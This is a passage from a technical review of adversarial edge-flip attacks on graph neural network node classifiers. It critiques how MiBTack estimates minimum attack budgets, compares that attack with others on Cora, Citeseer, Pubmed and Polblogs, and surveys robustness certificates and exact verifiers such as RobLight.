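Each failed test rules out only one set of flips, not every set of that size, so MiBTack's search is not guaranteed to end with the optimal set and the minimum budget, although Zhang and colleagues write that it does. In the example with a minimum budget of three, MiBTack tests pairs of flips in about 400 of its last 800 rounds. A target in Cora has 3.08 million possible pairs, so even 400 different pairs would be about 0.01% of them. Many of the tests probably repeat the same pair, because the algorithm has no random element after the start and its steps keep shrinking.

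The ablation shows that this kind of search can stop too early. Without the starting trial, MiBTack still crosses the boundary repeatedly and settles on a budget, but on Cora it used 34 more flips in total than the full version. The full version's attacks succeeded, so the variant's budgets exceeded the true minimums by at least that many flips. The full version has the same stopping rule, so it could also have missed smaller sets of flips without any sign of failure.

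Sparse attacks on images give similar evidence. *A modified exact penalty approach for general constrained ℓ₀-sparse optimization problems* (2025) compares three solvers on the same model and the same 100 images of handwritten digits. The solvers changed about 11, 17 and 29 pixels on average, so at least two of these averages are well above the minimum, and the third may be too.

Zhang and colleagues explain why MiBTack should settle at the boundary, but do not prove that it reaches the minimum. Proving that the search converges would not be enough to show this. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025), for example, guarantees that its image attack reaches a stationary point, where the gradient no longer points to an improvement, but a much smaller attack may still exist elsewhere.

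Lu and colleagues define the robustness radius as the largest budget at which no attack succeeds. If an attack succeeds with a budget of three, a tester must show that the radius is two to prove that three is the minimum. Brute force can do this for a target in Cora. An attack that succeeds with a budget of one needs no such proof if the model classifies the node correctly on the unchanged graph.

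Much of the Cora result may therefore be exact. The total was 330 flips for 250 targets, so if every target counted for at least one flip, at least 170 of them took exactly one. One flip is the minimum for any target that the model originally classified correctly. On Polblogs the average was nearly eight flips per target, so most of the budgets found there are far too large to check by brute force.

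### Memory and gradients

MiBTack's memory use grows with the square of the number of nodes, and Zhang and colleagues suggest using PRBCD's random blocks to reduce it. The PRBCD implementation in PyTorch Geometric, a software library for GNNs, requires the block to be larger than the budget.

Random blocks would also carry PRBCD's risk of never testing a useful flip. An attacker who can change only the target's own edges can avoid this risk by putting them all into one block. For Pubmed, that block would contain 19,716 entries, compared with about 389 million in the full matrix.

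MiBTack also needs the model's gradients, including gradients for edges that do not exist yet. This is a problem with some defences. For example, before JacGCN makes a prediction, it removes edges between nodes whose features have too little in common. When MiBTack chose its flips against an ordinary GCN, JacGCN still classified about 70% of Cora targets correctly. Zhang and colleagues adapted the attack to add only edges that would survive the filter. For another defended model, RGCN, they used that model's own gradients in the search. Both changes made the attack succeed much more often, with a few more flips, but they require the attacker to know which defence is in use. Zhang and colleagues left attacks on models without accessible gradients to future work.

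## Minimum budgets measured on nodes and models

Zhang and colleagues ran MiBTack on 250 randomly chosen test nodes in each of the four benchmark graphs. They attacked three models, a GCN, an SGC and an APPNP, and kept the models' weights fixed in the main comparison. MiBTack made every model misclassify every target. With a GCN, it needed between one and two flips per target on the citation networks and nearly eight on Polblogs:

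| Graph | MiBTack, total flips | MiBTack, flips per target | FGA, total flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 330 | 1.3 | 384 |
| Citeseer | 444 | 1.8 | 484 |
| Pubmed | 348 | 1.4 | 357 |
| Polblogs | 1,961 | 7.8 | 2,038 |

These are found budgets, so the true averages may be lower.

### The comparison with seven other attacks

On three of the graphs, Nettack came closer than FGA to MiBTack's flip counts, with 357 flips on Cora, 354 on Pubmed and 2,011 on Polblogs. The other five attacks compared with MiBTack were PGD, PRBCD and three that choose flips at random.

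Zhang and colleagues write that MiBTack improved most on Polblogs, and suggest that this is because greedy attacks accumulate more errors when a target needs many flips. MiBTack did save the most flips on Polblogs when attacking a GCN, but the percentage saved was larger on Cora than on Polblogs for all three models. Against an APPNP, it used 25% fewer flips than the best greedy attack on Cora and 2% fewer on Polblogs. These percentages do not support the explanation about accumulating errors.

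MiBTack also needed more flips than other attacks in some comparisons. On Pubmed, Nettack needed 359 flips against an SGC, compared with MiBTack's 364, and 514 against an APPNP, compared with 527. On Citeseer with a GCN, the lowest total was 438, compared with the 444 in the table for MiBTack. MiBTack's totals were therefore at least five, thirteen and six flips above the true minimum. The excess is probably larger, since Nettack may have found smaller sets for some targets and MiBTack for others. Keeping the smaller set for each target would give a tighter bound, but the paper reports only totals.

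The comparison with FGA and Nettack is reasonably fair because both kept adding flips until the model misclassified the target or they had made 1,000 flips. The totals for PGD and PRBCD mostly reflect their budgets, which were set by a rule based on node degree. On Polblogs with a GCN, each used about 28 flips per target, and the average blog has 27 links. It would have been fairer to start them at a budget of one flip and raise it until the attack succeeded.

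On Pubmed with a GCN, PGD left 27 of the 250 targets correctly classified, while PRBCD left only four with the same budgets. At least 23 of PGD's failures therefore came from its search rather than the budget rule, because a successful set of edge changes existed within the budget.

Random attacks can need fewer flips when they aim at a single wrong class. DICE connects the target to nodes from any other class, while a variant, DICE-t, uses nodes from only one. On Pubmed with a GCN, DICE needed 4,857 flips in total and DICE-t needed 1,386. On Polblogs, where there is only one wrong class, both needed 7,261. This supports the reasoning behind MiBTack's starting trial, because flips towards different classes partly cancel out.

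The reported totals evidently leave out most of the flips spent on failed attacks, so they are comparable only between attacks that succeeded on every target. For example, purely random flips left 73 of the Pubmed targets (29%) correctly classified by the GCN. Counting 1,000 flips for each of these failures would have added 73,000 flips, but the reported total is only 2,935.

### How much the totals could vary

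Zhang and colleagues do not state how they counted targets that the model misclassified from the start. Suppose there were 40 of these on Cora. The other 210 targets needed an average of 1.57 flips each if the 40 were counted as zero flips, or 1.38 if they were counted as one flip each. The counting rule could also distort the comparison between attacks. If one attack checked the unchanged graph first and another always made at least one flip, their totals would differ by 40 flips for this reason alone, which is more than MiBTack's 27-flip lead over Nettack on Cora.

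The paper reports no run times, so it doesn't show how much computation it takes to save those flips. It also gives no measure of variation, so the leads of five or six flips on Pubmed could reverse if the experiment were repeated.

Training the same kind of model differently can change its robustness considerably. In *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*, Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025) compared ways of setting a network's initial weights and found gaps in robustness of up to 50%. They also proved an upper limit on how far an attack of a given size can move a GCN's output. The limit rises with the size of the initial weights and the number of training rounds. In its basic form, the limit contains a factor for each layer that doubles every round. After 200 rounds it is far too loose to predict a minimum budget, so the experiments are better evidence that the initial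 weights matter.

The minimum budget also depends on which nodes are labelled. *Complex Network Effects on the Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks* (2023) compares random labels with GreedyCover, which chooses training nodes so that the remaining nodes have labelled neighbours. The attacker could change only edges not attached to the target. On Cora, Citeseer and Polblogs, but not Pubmed, the attacker needed at least as many edge changes with GreedyCover as with random labels, and often more. The FGA attack produced no Pubmed results within the 24 hours allowed per trial, which gives some idea of how long an attack can take when it has to consider edges throughout a large graph.

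*Topological Effects on Attacks Against Vertex Classification* (2020) measures how many flips an attacker needs to reach a given success rate, whereas MiBTack reports totals. For the earlier five nodes with minimum budgets of 0, 1, 1, 2 and 4, an attacker needs one flip per node to succeed on 60% of them and four to succeed on all. The paper averages this measure over five trials and reports standard errors. If the attack never reaches the success rate, the paper records one more flip than it tried. The budget required for 60% success doesn't depend on how robust the remaining 40% of nodes are, but a few very robust nodes can dominate an average budget.

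### Budgets for different models

APPNP needed more flips than the GCN and SGC in most of Zhang and colleagues' tests. Three graphs show the pattern clearly:

| Graph | GCN, flips per target | SGC, flips per target | APPNP, flips per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Pubmed | 1.4 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Polblogs | 7.8 | 13.3 | 22.0 |

All these figures come from MiBTack. Zhang and colleagues suggest that APPNP depends less on edges because it keeps information from each node's own features. This is plausible for the citation networks, but it explains less on Polblogs, where APPNP's advantage is largest even though the nodes have no features.

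Training settings may account for part of the difference. The APPNP had 64 hidden units and the GCN had 16. The GCN's weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, was also a hundred times that of the other two models. On Polblogs, attacks on the SGC needed 70% more flips than attacks on the GCN. Attributing that gap to the missing ReLU would require training both models with the same settings or tuning each one separately.

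Ngo and colleagues tuned their models and found that tuning could change the results a great deal. For one attack on GIN, a GNN that adds up neighbours' vectors instead of averaging them, the success rate after retraining differed by about 15 percentage points between tuned and fixed settings. On Cora and Citeseer, tuned models were usually easier to attack.

In the same benchmark, GraphSAGE, a GNN that processes a node's own vector separately from those of its neighbours, was the most robust model on the three citation networks. Nettack succeeded on 44.8% of targets with GraphSAGE and 48.5% with GIN, averaged over budgets of one to five flips. But the attacks used substitute models to select flips, and PRBCD was much less effective when the substitute differed from the model under attack. GraphSAGE may therefore have seemed more robust because the flips were chosen for another model, not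 because its minimum budgets were larger.

Results on a larger graph support this doubt. On the citation graph of 169,000 arXiv papers, Ngo and colleagues also ran SGA, which saves time by working on a small part of the graph around the target. With five flips, SGA succeeded on 71% of targets with GraphSAGE and 59% with a GCN. PRBCD gave the opposite ranking, with 28% for GraphSAGE and 39% for the GCN. Its success rate against GraphSAGE also fell from 25% with two flips to 22% with three. A perfect search would not do worse with a larger budget on the same targets, so these rates depend partly on how well the search works.

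### Degree and easy targets

Nodes with more neighbours usually take more flips. Zhang and colleagues plotted each target's found budget against its degree in Cora and Citeseer, and the fitted straight line sloped upwards for both graphs. Many nodes lay below the line, with found budgets of less than half their degree. These nodes must have at least three neighbours, because one flip is at least half the degree of a node with one or two.

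The earlier mean-score example gives a reason for the slope. The target and its m neighbours each score +1, so their scores sum to m + 1. Each added node lowers the sum by 2, so the attacker needs more than (m + 1)/2 additions to make it negative, which means three for a node with four neighbours and 15 for one with 28. If each added node scored −4, eight would be enough for the node with 28 neighbours. The budget rises in proportion to the degree, and it rises less steeply when the added nodes more strongly favour another class.

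The totals for whole graphs are consistent with this. PRBCD's budgets equalled the targets' degrees, so its totals give a rough count of the targets' existing edges. By that count, MiBTack used about 0.43 flips per edge on Cora and 0.28 on Polblogs, although an average Polblogs target took about six times as many flips as an average Cora target. Part of the difference in flips per edge arises because a successful attack needs at least one flip, and one flip is already a large share of a typical Cora paper's edge count.

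Later studies also find that low-degree nodes are easier to attack. *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (2026) reports markedly higher success on low-degree nodes in the Products graph. *HeTa* (2025), which studies attacks that add fake nodes to graphs with several kinds of relations, derives that the attack's gradient grows as the target's degree falls. This supports the trend but doesn't give the number of flips needed, because a gradient describes only very small changes. *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that, in a graph where most neighbours share a class, low-degree targets are easier to attack, and connecting a target to a low-degree node does more damage than connecting it to a high-degree one. The weights in the GCN formula imply both effects.

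In undefended models that Ngo and colleagues retrained after the attack, success rates on high-degree nodes were only 5% to 28%. Studies usually follow Nettack's experiments and choose 40 targets, some by margin and others at random. In a sparse graph, few of these nodes have high degree, so models look more fragile than they would on a denser graph. But Ngo and colleagues allowed at most five edge flips in the main comparison. MiBTack changed every target's prediction on Polblogs with an average of 7.8 edge flips, so a node that resists five may still be vulnerable to eight or ten.

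Degree alone doesn't determine the budget. Ngo and colleagues found that nodes with small margins were also easy to attack. *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge* (2026) identifies nodes that differ from their neighbours as another common target, because those neighbours give weaker support to the correct class. A well-connected paper that cites work on several topics could therefore lie far below the regression line. Low degree and low similarity can be checked without running an attack, and *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge* uses both to choose which nodes to protect.

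### Graphs whose neighbours disagree

Homophily, the share of edges that join two nodes of the same class, is 81% in Cora, according to *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026). In artificial graphs with varying homophily, the paper's guarantees against changes to the training graph began to help at about 60% and became strong above 70%. A guarantee gives a lower bound on the budget an attack needs, so weak guarantees at low homophily could mean either that attacks are easy or that the proof method works poorly there.

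Ngo and colleagues compared attacks on graphs with high and low homophily. The figures are averages over seven attacks and four undefended models:

| Flips allowed | Success with high homophily | Success with low homophily |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.8% | 34.0% |
| 5 | 52.2% | 46.9% |

On graphs with low homophily, more targets changed prediction after one edge flip, but more also kept their prediction after five, so the budgets found were more spread out. Homophily may not fully explain this, because the low-homophily graphs are also denser. Squirrel and Chameleon have about 42 and 16 edges per node, compared with about two in Cora. High-degree nodes would probably withstand five flips more often, whatever the classes of their neighbours.

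The choice of attack mattered far more on these graphs than on the citation networks, where PRBCD and Nettack were usually within a few percentage points of each other. With one flip on Squirrel, PRBCD made a GCN misclassify 70% of targets, while Nettack managed only 2%. A tester who used only Nettack would record found budgets above one for nearly all targets, even though at least about 70% have a minimum budget of one. The two attacks' agreement on citation networks therefore doesn't show how well either one searches on other graphs.

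Results on small graphs with low homophily also vary more between runs. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) reports attacks on GCNs with a budget of ten on Texas and Wisconsin, two networks of university web pages. PGD's success rate had a standard deviation of 10 to 22 percentage points. A single total like those reported for MiBTack would therefore be of little use for comparing attacks on these graphs.

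### Confidence and fragile nodes

An operator might hope that a model's confidence, the probability it gives to its predicted class, shows which predictions are fragile. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, about 80% of predictions made with 80% confidence should be correct.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with a method that Qin and colleagues (2020) had used on image classifiers in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*. They sorted nodes by the smallest budget found to flip each one's prediction, split them into ten equal groups, and compared each group's accuracy with its average confidence. Both rose with the budget, but the GCN was over-confident in the most fragile groups, where its confidence was higher than its accuracy, and under-confident in the sturdier ones.

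If the minimum budget is measured against the true label, misclassified nodes have a budget of zero, and this alone could produce the pattern. Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 nodes correctly and gives every prediction 80% confidence, so it is calibrated overall. Sorting the nodes by minimum budget and splitting them into ten equal groups puts the 20 wrong predictions in the first two groups. Accuracy is then 0% in those two groups and 100% in the other eight, while confidence is 80% in all ten. The model appears over-confident about fragile nodes and under-confident about sturdy ones, although its confidence is unrelated to the number of edge changes needed.

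Counting the misclassified nodes as one flip instead of zero would weaken this effect but not remove it. Groups with budgets of two or more would still contain only nodes that the model had classified correctly, apart from any that the first flip corrected. Their accuracy would be close to 100%, and their average confidence would nearly always be lower than that. At least 170 of the 250 Cora targets would also be tied at a found budget of one, so at least six of the ten groups would contain only one-flip nodes, and something other than the budget would decide the order of those nodes.

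A better test would count the edge changes needed to flip the model's original prediction, whether that prediction was right or wrong. Accuracy could then vary between groups. Zhang and colleagues do not say whether they did this for the confidence experiment. If they did not, the turning point from over-confidence to under-confidence is weak evidence about GCNs. The pattern could still be real, since they cite earlier work that found GNNs under-confident in general, and *Understanding and Mitigating Under-Confidence in GNNs from the Final Layer* (2025) addresses the same problem.

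Confidence is an even poorer guide once an attacker has changed some edges. *The Confidence Trap* adapts FGA to change a GNN's confidence instead of its prediction, and can raise confidence almost to 1. Lowering it is harder, and many attempts fail, especially when confidence starts at about 0.55. An operator who sends low-confidence predictions for human review could therefore miss a node whose confidence an attacker has raised.

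### Attacks adapted to defended models

Edge flips chosen to attack one model may have little effect on another. JacGCN kept about 70% accuracy on the Cora targets when MiBTack's flips were computed against an ordinary GCN. JacGCN filters edges by dividing the number of words that two connected papers share by the number that occur in either, and it removes the edge if the result is below 0.03. For two papers with 18 words each, one shared word gives a score of 1/35 ≈ 0.029, so the edge is removed, while two shared words give 2/34 ≈ 0.059, which is enough to keep it.

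Once attackers know the rule, they can choose nodes that share just enough words with the target. Zhang and colleagues adapted attacks to JacGCN and to RGCN, which gives less weight to neighbours whose representations are uncertain. In some tests, these attacks reduced the defended model's accuracy to zero with only a few more flips. JacGCN's accuracy had therefore been 70% mostly because the original flips were unsuited to attacking it.

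Ngo and colleagues report strong results for another defence, GNNGuard, which also removes edges between dissimilar nodes. With one edge flip, the seven attacks succeeded on an average of 5% of targets in the citation networks. The attackers did not know which defence they faced, and Ngo and colleagues did not study attacks designed to get around a particular defence. They ran a version of PRBCD directly against the defended models, but this made little difference. MiBTack's adaptation to JacGCN may have helped more because it built the filter's rule into the search, whereas a gradient does not show which edges will fall below a threshold.

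A crude baseline in the benchmark also suggests that the attacks on defended models were far from optimal. It uses no gradients and chooses nodes by their degree and features, yet on the citation networks it did better than every other attack in 19 of 45 tests of test-time attacks on defended models. The budgets that the more sophisticated attacks find on these models could therefore be well above the minimum.

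*GJDNet* (2026), which proposes a newer defence, reports that the accuracy of GCN, RGCN and a Jaccard filter drops sharply on Cora when Nettack makes more than two changes, while its own model remains stable. But Nettack chooses its changes using a linear stand-in for a GCN, so the result shows only that GJDNet resists those particular changes. A search using GJDNet's own gradients might flip a prediction with fewer.

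A defence can also get a high budget by discarding the graph. On Chameleon, GNNGuard removed every edge, and no attack in Ngo and colleagues' benchmark succeeded against it. If a model never uses edges, the minimum budget of a correctly classified node is infinite, but the model also loses any benefit from the connections. Testers should therefore report accuracy on the unchanged graph alongside the budgets. Such a model can also be over-robust, meaning that it keeps the same prediction even when edge changes have altered the correct class.

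### Attacks that survive retraining

Retraining can undo an attack that only just crosses the decision boundary. On Polblogs, Zhang and colleagues found that MiBTack left targets closer to the boundary than FGA or Nettack did. PRBCD pushed many targets much further past it but failed to flip some targets.

MiBTack's attacks survive retraining more often if a wrong class must lead the correct one by a set probability. As Zhang and colleagues raised the required lead from 0 to 0.20 on Cora and Citeseer, accuracy on the target nodes after retraining fell towards zero for all three models. The larger lead took extra edge flips to guard against changes in the weights, so the total number of flips is not an estimate of the minimum budget.

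Ngo and colleagues found that attacks on undefended models succeeded more often after retraining, on average, although Zhang and colleagues describe retraining as the harder case for an attacker. With one flip on the citation networks, retraining raised Nettack's success rate from 27.8% to 32.5%. A fixed-budget attack uses its flip to do as much damage as possible and doesn't deliberately stay near the decision boundary. Retraining also lets the changed edge affect the weights, which may do further damage.

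Some of the increase may not come from the attack. Retraining can change predictions for nodes near the boundary even if the graph stays the same, and a fifth of the benchmark's targets were chosen for their low margins. Against the defended model RUNG on Squirrel, one Nettack flip succeeded on 0.3% of targets before retraining and 6.5% after. FGA's rate rose from 1.9% to 20.5%. To separate the two effects, a tester would need to also retrain the model on the unchanged graph and count how many targets it then misclassifies.

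## Proving that no smaller attack exists

A successful attack gives an upper bound on a node's minimum budget, and a certificate gives a lower bound by proving that no attack within a certain budget changes the prediction. If an attack succeeds with five edge changes and a certificate rules out every attack with up to two, the minimum budget is three, four or five. A certificate for up to four changes would prove that it is five.

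Both bounds must apply to the same model, the same correct class and the same permitted flips. An attack that only deletes edges still gives a valid upper bound if the attacker can also add them. A certificate that only covers deletions doesn't give a valid lower bound in that case, because adding edges may change the prediction even when deleting them can't. In the earlier mean-score example, no set of deletions could change the prediction, but three additions could.

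Certificates also give a lower limit for the accuracy curve. Suppose a model classifies 100 nodes correctly. With two flips per node, an attack changes the prediction for 25 of them, and a certificate proves that no attack can change it for another 60. The model's accuracy on these nodes under the strongest possible attack at that budget is therefore between 60% and 75%. The remaining 15 nodes are undecided because the attack failed on them but the certificate couldn't rule out a stronger one.

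### Early certificates

*Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* (Bojchevski and Günnemann, 2019) introduced the first certificate for edge changes. The certificate applies to a close relative of APPNP, in which each node's final scores are a weighted average of all the nodes' initial predictions. The weights come from a random walk that, at each step, follows a random edge with probability 0.85 and otherwise jumps back to the target node. A node's weight is the share of time the walk spends there.

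The attacker tries to redirect the walker towards nodes that favour a wrong class. Bojchevski and Günnemann start with any set of flips, calculate how much each possible flip would help, make the best ones at every node, and repeat until the set stops changing. They proved that this finds the worst possible attack if each node has its own limit on flips and there is no limit on the total.

An attacker who may make one flip per node, with no limit on the total, could make 2,995 flips in one version of Cora-ML. Adding a limit on the total makes the problem NP-hard, but solving a relaxed problem gives a lower bound on the margin. If the bound is positive, the node is safe. If it is negative, either an attack exists or the relaxation is too loose to rule one out.

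For this model, the exact method would still efficiently give the minimum budget for an attacker who can change only the edges leading out of the target, because the target's own limit is then also the limit on the total.

Zügner and Günnemann published a certificate for GCNs in 2020. It covers only edge deletions, according to *Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening* (Hojny, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Liu and colleagues classify it as an approximate method, which can end without an answer.

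Randomised smoothing instead changes the model to one that runs the GNN on many randomly altered copies of the graph and predicts the class with the most votes. Suppose the noise adds or removes the edge between each pair of nodes with probability 0.4. One flip by an attacker can then change a class's share of the vote by at most 1 − 2 · 0.4 = 0.2, so a class with more than 70% of the vote keeps its majority after that flip.

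Nobody can run the model on every possible copy, so the vote share is an estimate and the guarantee is probabilistic. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) uses 10,000 copies and a 95% confidence level. If the model assigns 7,200 of them to a class, we can be 95% confident that the class's true vote share is above 71%, which is enough in this example.

Strong noise also damages the graph. Flipping 40% of the node pairs in Cora would add more than a million random edges to about 5,000 real ones. With only 1% noise, a single flip by an attacker could change the vote share by up to 0.98, so the certificate would prove almost nothing. Any certificate obtained this way applies to the voting model, not to the original GNN, so it gives no lower bound for the budgets that MiBTack found. Certificates against poisoning, such as those in *Certifying Graph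 Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, don't give one either, because they cover changes made before training.

### Turning a GNN into constraints

Given enough time, an exact verifier either proves that no attack within a given budget succeeds or finds one that does, so raising the budget one edge change at a time until it finds an attack gives the minimum.

SCIP-MPNN, the verifier by Hojny and colleagues, translates the GNN into a mixed-integer program, which is a set of linear inequalities where some variables must be whole numbers. A general-purpose solver then looks for values that satisfy them all. Each edge has a variable A, equal to 1 if the edge is present and 0 if it is absent. A neighbour with value x contributes A · x, but a product of two variables isn't linear. If x is known to lie between l and u, the program can replace the product with a new variable m and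 four inequalities:

    l · A  ≤  m  ≤  u · A
    x − u · (1 − A)  ≤  m  ≤  x − l · (1 − A)

The first line forces m to be 0 when A is 0, and the second forces m to equal x when A is 1. A similar set of inequalities, with another binary variable, represents each ReLU.

Solvers usually begin by allowing A to be a fraction, and the limits l and u then matter a great deal. If x is 1 and A is 0.5, the product m should be 0.5. The inequalities allow m to be anything from −3.5 to 4.5 when the limits are −9 and 9, but only from 0 to 1 when they are 0 and 2. Loose limits admit many attacks that are impossible on a real graph, and the solver has to spend time ruling them out.

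Hojny and colleagues tighten the limits by accounting for how many edges the attacker can change. On ENZYMES, a set of small graphs that represent enzymes, this cut the SCIP solver's average time from 606 to 231 seconds.

SCIP-MPNN checks only one wrong class per node, so it can't prove a lower bound on attack size when there are more than two classes. Lu and colleagues measured the difference on a four-layer model for Cora. They found 194 nodes vulnerable to a single edge deletion when only the tested class counted, and 582 when any wrong class did.

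GNNev, the verifier by Liu and colleagues, checks every wrong class. Like SCIP-MPNN, it works with GraphSAGE models, not GCNs. SCIP-MPNN requires a model that adds up the neighbours' vectors, while GNNev can also handle models that take their mean or maximum. It gives every edge that the attacker may flip a variable p, equal to 1 if the attacker flips it. Its constraints have four parts:

- The sum of all p is at most the budget. Each node can also have its own limit.
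- An existing edge passes on the neighbour's vector if p is 0 and nothing if p is 1. For an absent edge, it is the other way round.
- Each layer's output follows from the previous layer's output and the model's weights.
- At least one wrong class scores as high as the predicted class or higher.

Any solution is a successful attack, with ties counted as successes. If the solver proves that no solution exists, the node is safe at that budget.

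### Tighter ranges from a limited budget

Before solving, GNNev calculates a range for every value in the network. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a node that combines the values of its neighbours when the attacker can make one flip. The neighbours' values are themselves uncertain, because flips elsewhere could alter them:

| Neighbour | Range of its value | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
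| P | 0 to 1 | nothing |
| Q | 2 to 3 | delete the edge |
| R | 3 to 5 | delete the edge |
| S | −3 to 4 | add an edge |
| T | −2 to 2 | add an edge |

If the node takes the mean, there are five cases to compare:

| Flip | Lowest mean | Highest mean |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0 + 2 + 3)/3 = 1.67 | (1 + 3 + 5)/3 = 3.00 |
| Delete Q | (0 + 3)/2 = 1.50 | (1 + 5)/2 = 3.00 |
| Delete R | (0 + 2)/2 = 1.00 | (1 + 3)/2 = 2.00 |
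| Add S | (0 + 2 + 3 − 3)/4 = 0.50 | (1 + 3 + 5 + 4)/4 = 3.25 |
| Add T | (0 + 2 + 3 − 2)/4 = 0.75 | (1 + 3 + 5 + 2)/4 = 2.75 |

The mean must therefore be between 0.50 and 3.25. Without the budget, the range would be −1.67 to 3.33, but reaching −1.67 would require four flips, deleting Q and R and adding S and T. If the node takes the maximum instead of the mean, the budget narrows the range from [−3, 5] to [2, 5].

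Even these tighter ranges widen quickly from layer to layer. In a three-layer model for Cora that sums the vectors of each node's neighbours, with one deletion allowed, the average range was 0.58 wide after the first layer, 7.5 after the second and 92 after the third.

GNNev then adds constraints to the solver one layer at a time, starting with the last layer. At first, the vectors from earlier layers can take any values within their ranges, including combinations that no real graph could produce. If no attack succeeds under these looser constraints, no real attack can succeed either, and GNNev stops. Otherwise, it adds the constraints for the layer before and solves again, reusing the solver's earlier work. A solution counts as an attack only if it satisfies the constraints for every layer. For robust nodes in Citeseer and a model that averages neighbors' vectors, this was faster than solving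 all the constraints at once in 82% of cases.

### RobLight: deciding one edge at a time

Lu and colleagues found that they could do better without a general-purpose solver. Their verifier, RobLight, begins by marking every edge that the attacker may flip as undecided. It then runs two quick checks:

1. It leaves all the undecided edges as they are in the original graph and runs the model. If the prediction is wrong, the flips made so far are a successful attack.
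2. It passes ranges through the layers to find the lowest and highest score that each class could get, whatever happens to the undecided edges. If the predicted class is certain to win, no attack is possible.

If neither check gives an answer, RobLight picks an undecided edge and considers two cases, one where the attacker flips it and has one fewer flip left, and one where it stays as it is. RobLight repeats the checks for each case and branches again where necessary.

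For the second check, let low(c) and high(c) be the limits on the score of class c. The predicted class c is safe if low(c) ≥ high(k) for every other class k, because in every possible graph

    score(c)  ≥  low(c)  ≥  high(k)  ≥  score(k)

The paper states the condition backwards, as high(c) < low(k), which would prove that the model misclassifies the node in every possible graph.

To illustrate the search, suppose a model adds up the scores of a target and its neighbours, and predicts class A if the sum is positive. The target scores +2 and its four neighbours score +3, +2, −1 and −2, so the sum is 4. The attacker can only delete edges. Each lowest sum in the table is calculated as if the budget were unlimited, unless no deletions are left.

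| Budget | Edges decided so far | Sum if the others stay | Lowest possible sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 4 | −1 | branch |
| 1 | +3 deleted | 1 | 1 (no flips left) | no attack |
| 1 | +3 kept | 4 | 2 | no attack |
| 2 | none | 4 | −1 | branch |
| 2 | +3 deleted | 1 | −1 | branch |
| 2 | +3 and +2 deleted | −1 | −1 | attack |

The first three rows prove that one deletion isn't enough. The last row gives an attack with two, so the minimum budget is two.

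Several shortcuts make RobLight fast. It picks edges close to the target first, because they affect the prediction most. After each decision, it recalculates only the values that the edge can affect. It also multiplies each neighbour's vector by the model's weights before calculating ranges, which accounts for the vector's entries being either all present or all absent. Suppose a neighbour whose edge is undecided has the vector (5, 5), and the model subtracts the second entry from the first. The neighbour contributes 0 with or without its edge. If RobLight calculated the ranges first, each entry could vary separately from 0 to 5, and the calculated range for the contribution would be −5 to 5.

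With a budget of ten, RobLight took an average of 0.002 seconds on a four-layer sum model with all its shortcuts and 5.1 seconds with none. These averages cover only the Cora nodes that every version of RobLight could solve. The budget-aware ranges that GNNev uses made almost no difference here.

The search still takes exponential time, but the time grows slowly enough for the search to be useful. In the same test, RobLight typically ran its checks about 2^(0.29(F + 1)) times, where F is the number of edges the attacker may delete. For 40 edges, that is about 3,800 runs, compared with 1.2 billion possible sets of up to ten deletions. For 80 edges, it is about 12 million runs.

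Lu and colleagues also ran GNNev on their four-layer models, with a limit of 300 seconds per task. With sum aggregation on Cora, RobLight solved 10,826 of 10,832 tasks and GNNev solved 8,122. RobLight averaged 0.22 seconds per solved task, and GNNev averaged 23 seconds. In the revised version of their paper, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that RobLight is faster, but point out that, unlike methods based on mixed-integer programming, it can't produce a proof that a separate program can check.

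An exact method can still give wrong answers if the software has bugs or rounds numbers badly, so independent checks would be valuable. When Hojny and colleagues compared solvers on MUTAG, a set of small molecules, they left out 291 of 1,880 tasks because the answers conflicted. Lu and colleagues attribute such errors to a bug in the version of SCIP-MPNN that uses the commercial solver Gurobi. This version can miss attacks that exist.

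### Exact minimum budgets for deletions

RobLight can also find a node's robustness radius. Whenever it finds an attack, it lowers the budget and looks for a smaller one. The minimum budget is the radius plus one, so a single deletion can flip the prediction for a node with a radius of zero.

Lu and colleagues computed the radius for every node in five graphs, with a limit of 600 seconds per node. The table shows the minimum budgets calculated from their results for four-layer models with sum aggregation. Wisconsin is the low-homophily network of university web pages.

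| Fewest deletions that change the prediction | Cora | Citeseer | Wisconsin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 580 | 521 | 62 |
| 2 | 349 | 206 | 23 |
| 3 | 172 | 87 | 10 |
| 4 | 94 | 40 | 1 |
| 5 or more | 49 | 44 | 7 |
| No set of deletions works | 1,447 | 2,388 | 141 |
| Timed out | 17 | 26 | 7 |
| All nodes | 2,708 | 3,312 | 251 |

Except for the time-outs, these attacks are proven to be the smallest possible. On Cora, 53% of nodes keep their prediction no matter which edges the attacker deletes. Of those that can be flipped, 89% need three deletions or fewer.

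Many nodes resist every deletion, partly because the graphs are sparse. The edges are directed, and a node receives information only along incoming edges. Cora averages 2.0 incoming edges per node and Citeseer averages 1.4, so many nodes have little or nothing for the attacker to delete. No node has a minimum budget of zero, because the original prediction counts as correct.

A node that times out may still be vulnerable. With the budget fixed at one, RobLight found attacks on 582 Cora nodes, two more than in the table. These two are presumably among the 17 time-outs, since the search for the radius tries larger budgets before smaller ones.

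The largest radius in the tests was 11, for one Wisconsin page and a model with mean aggregation. Flipping its prediction takes 12 deletions, and proving this took 112 seconds. When one deletion could flip a node's prediction, the proof usually took about a hundredth of a second. The proof for one Cora node with a radius of 8, in a model with max aggregation, took 597 seconds, just under the time limit. Some of the nodes that timed out may therefore have larger radii than any in the results.

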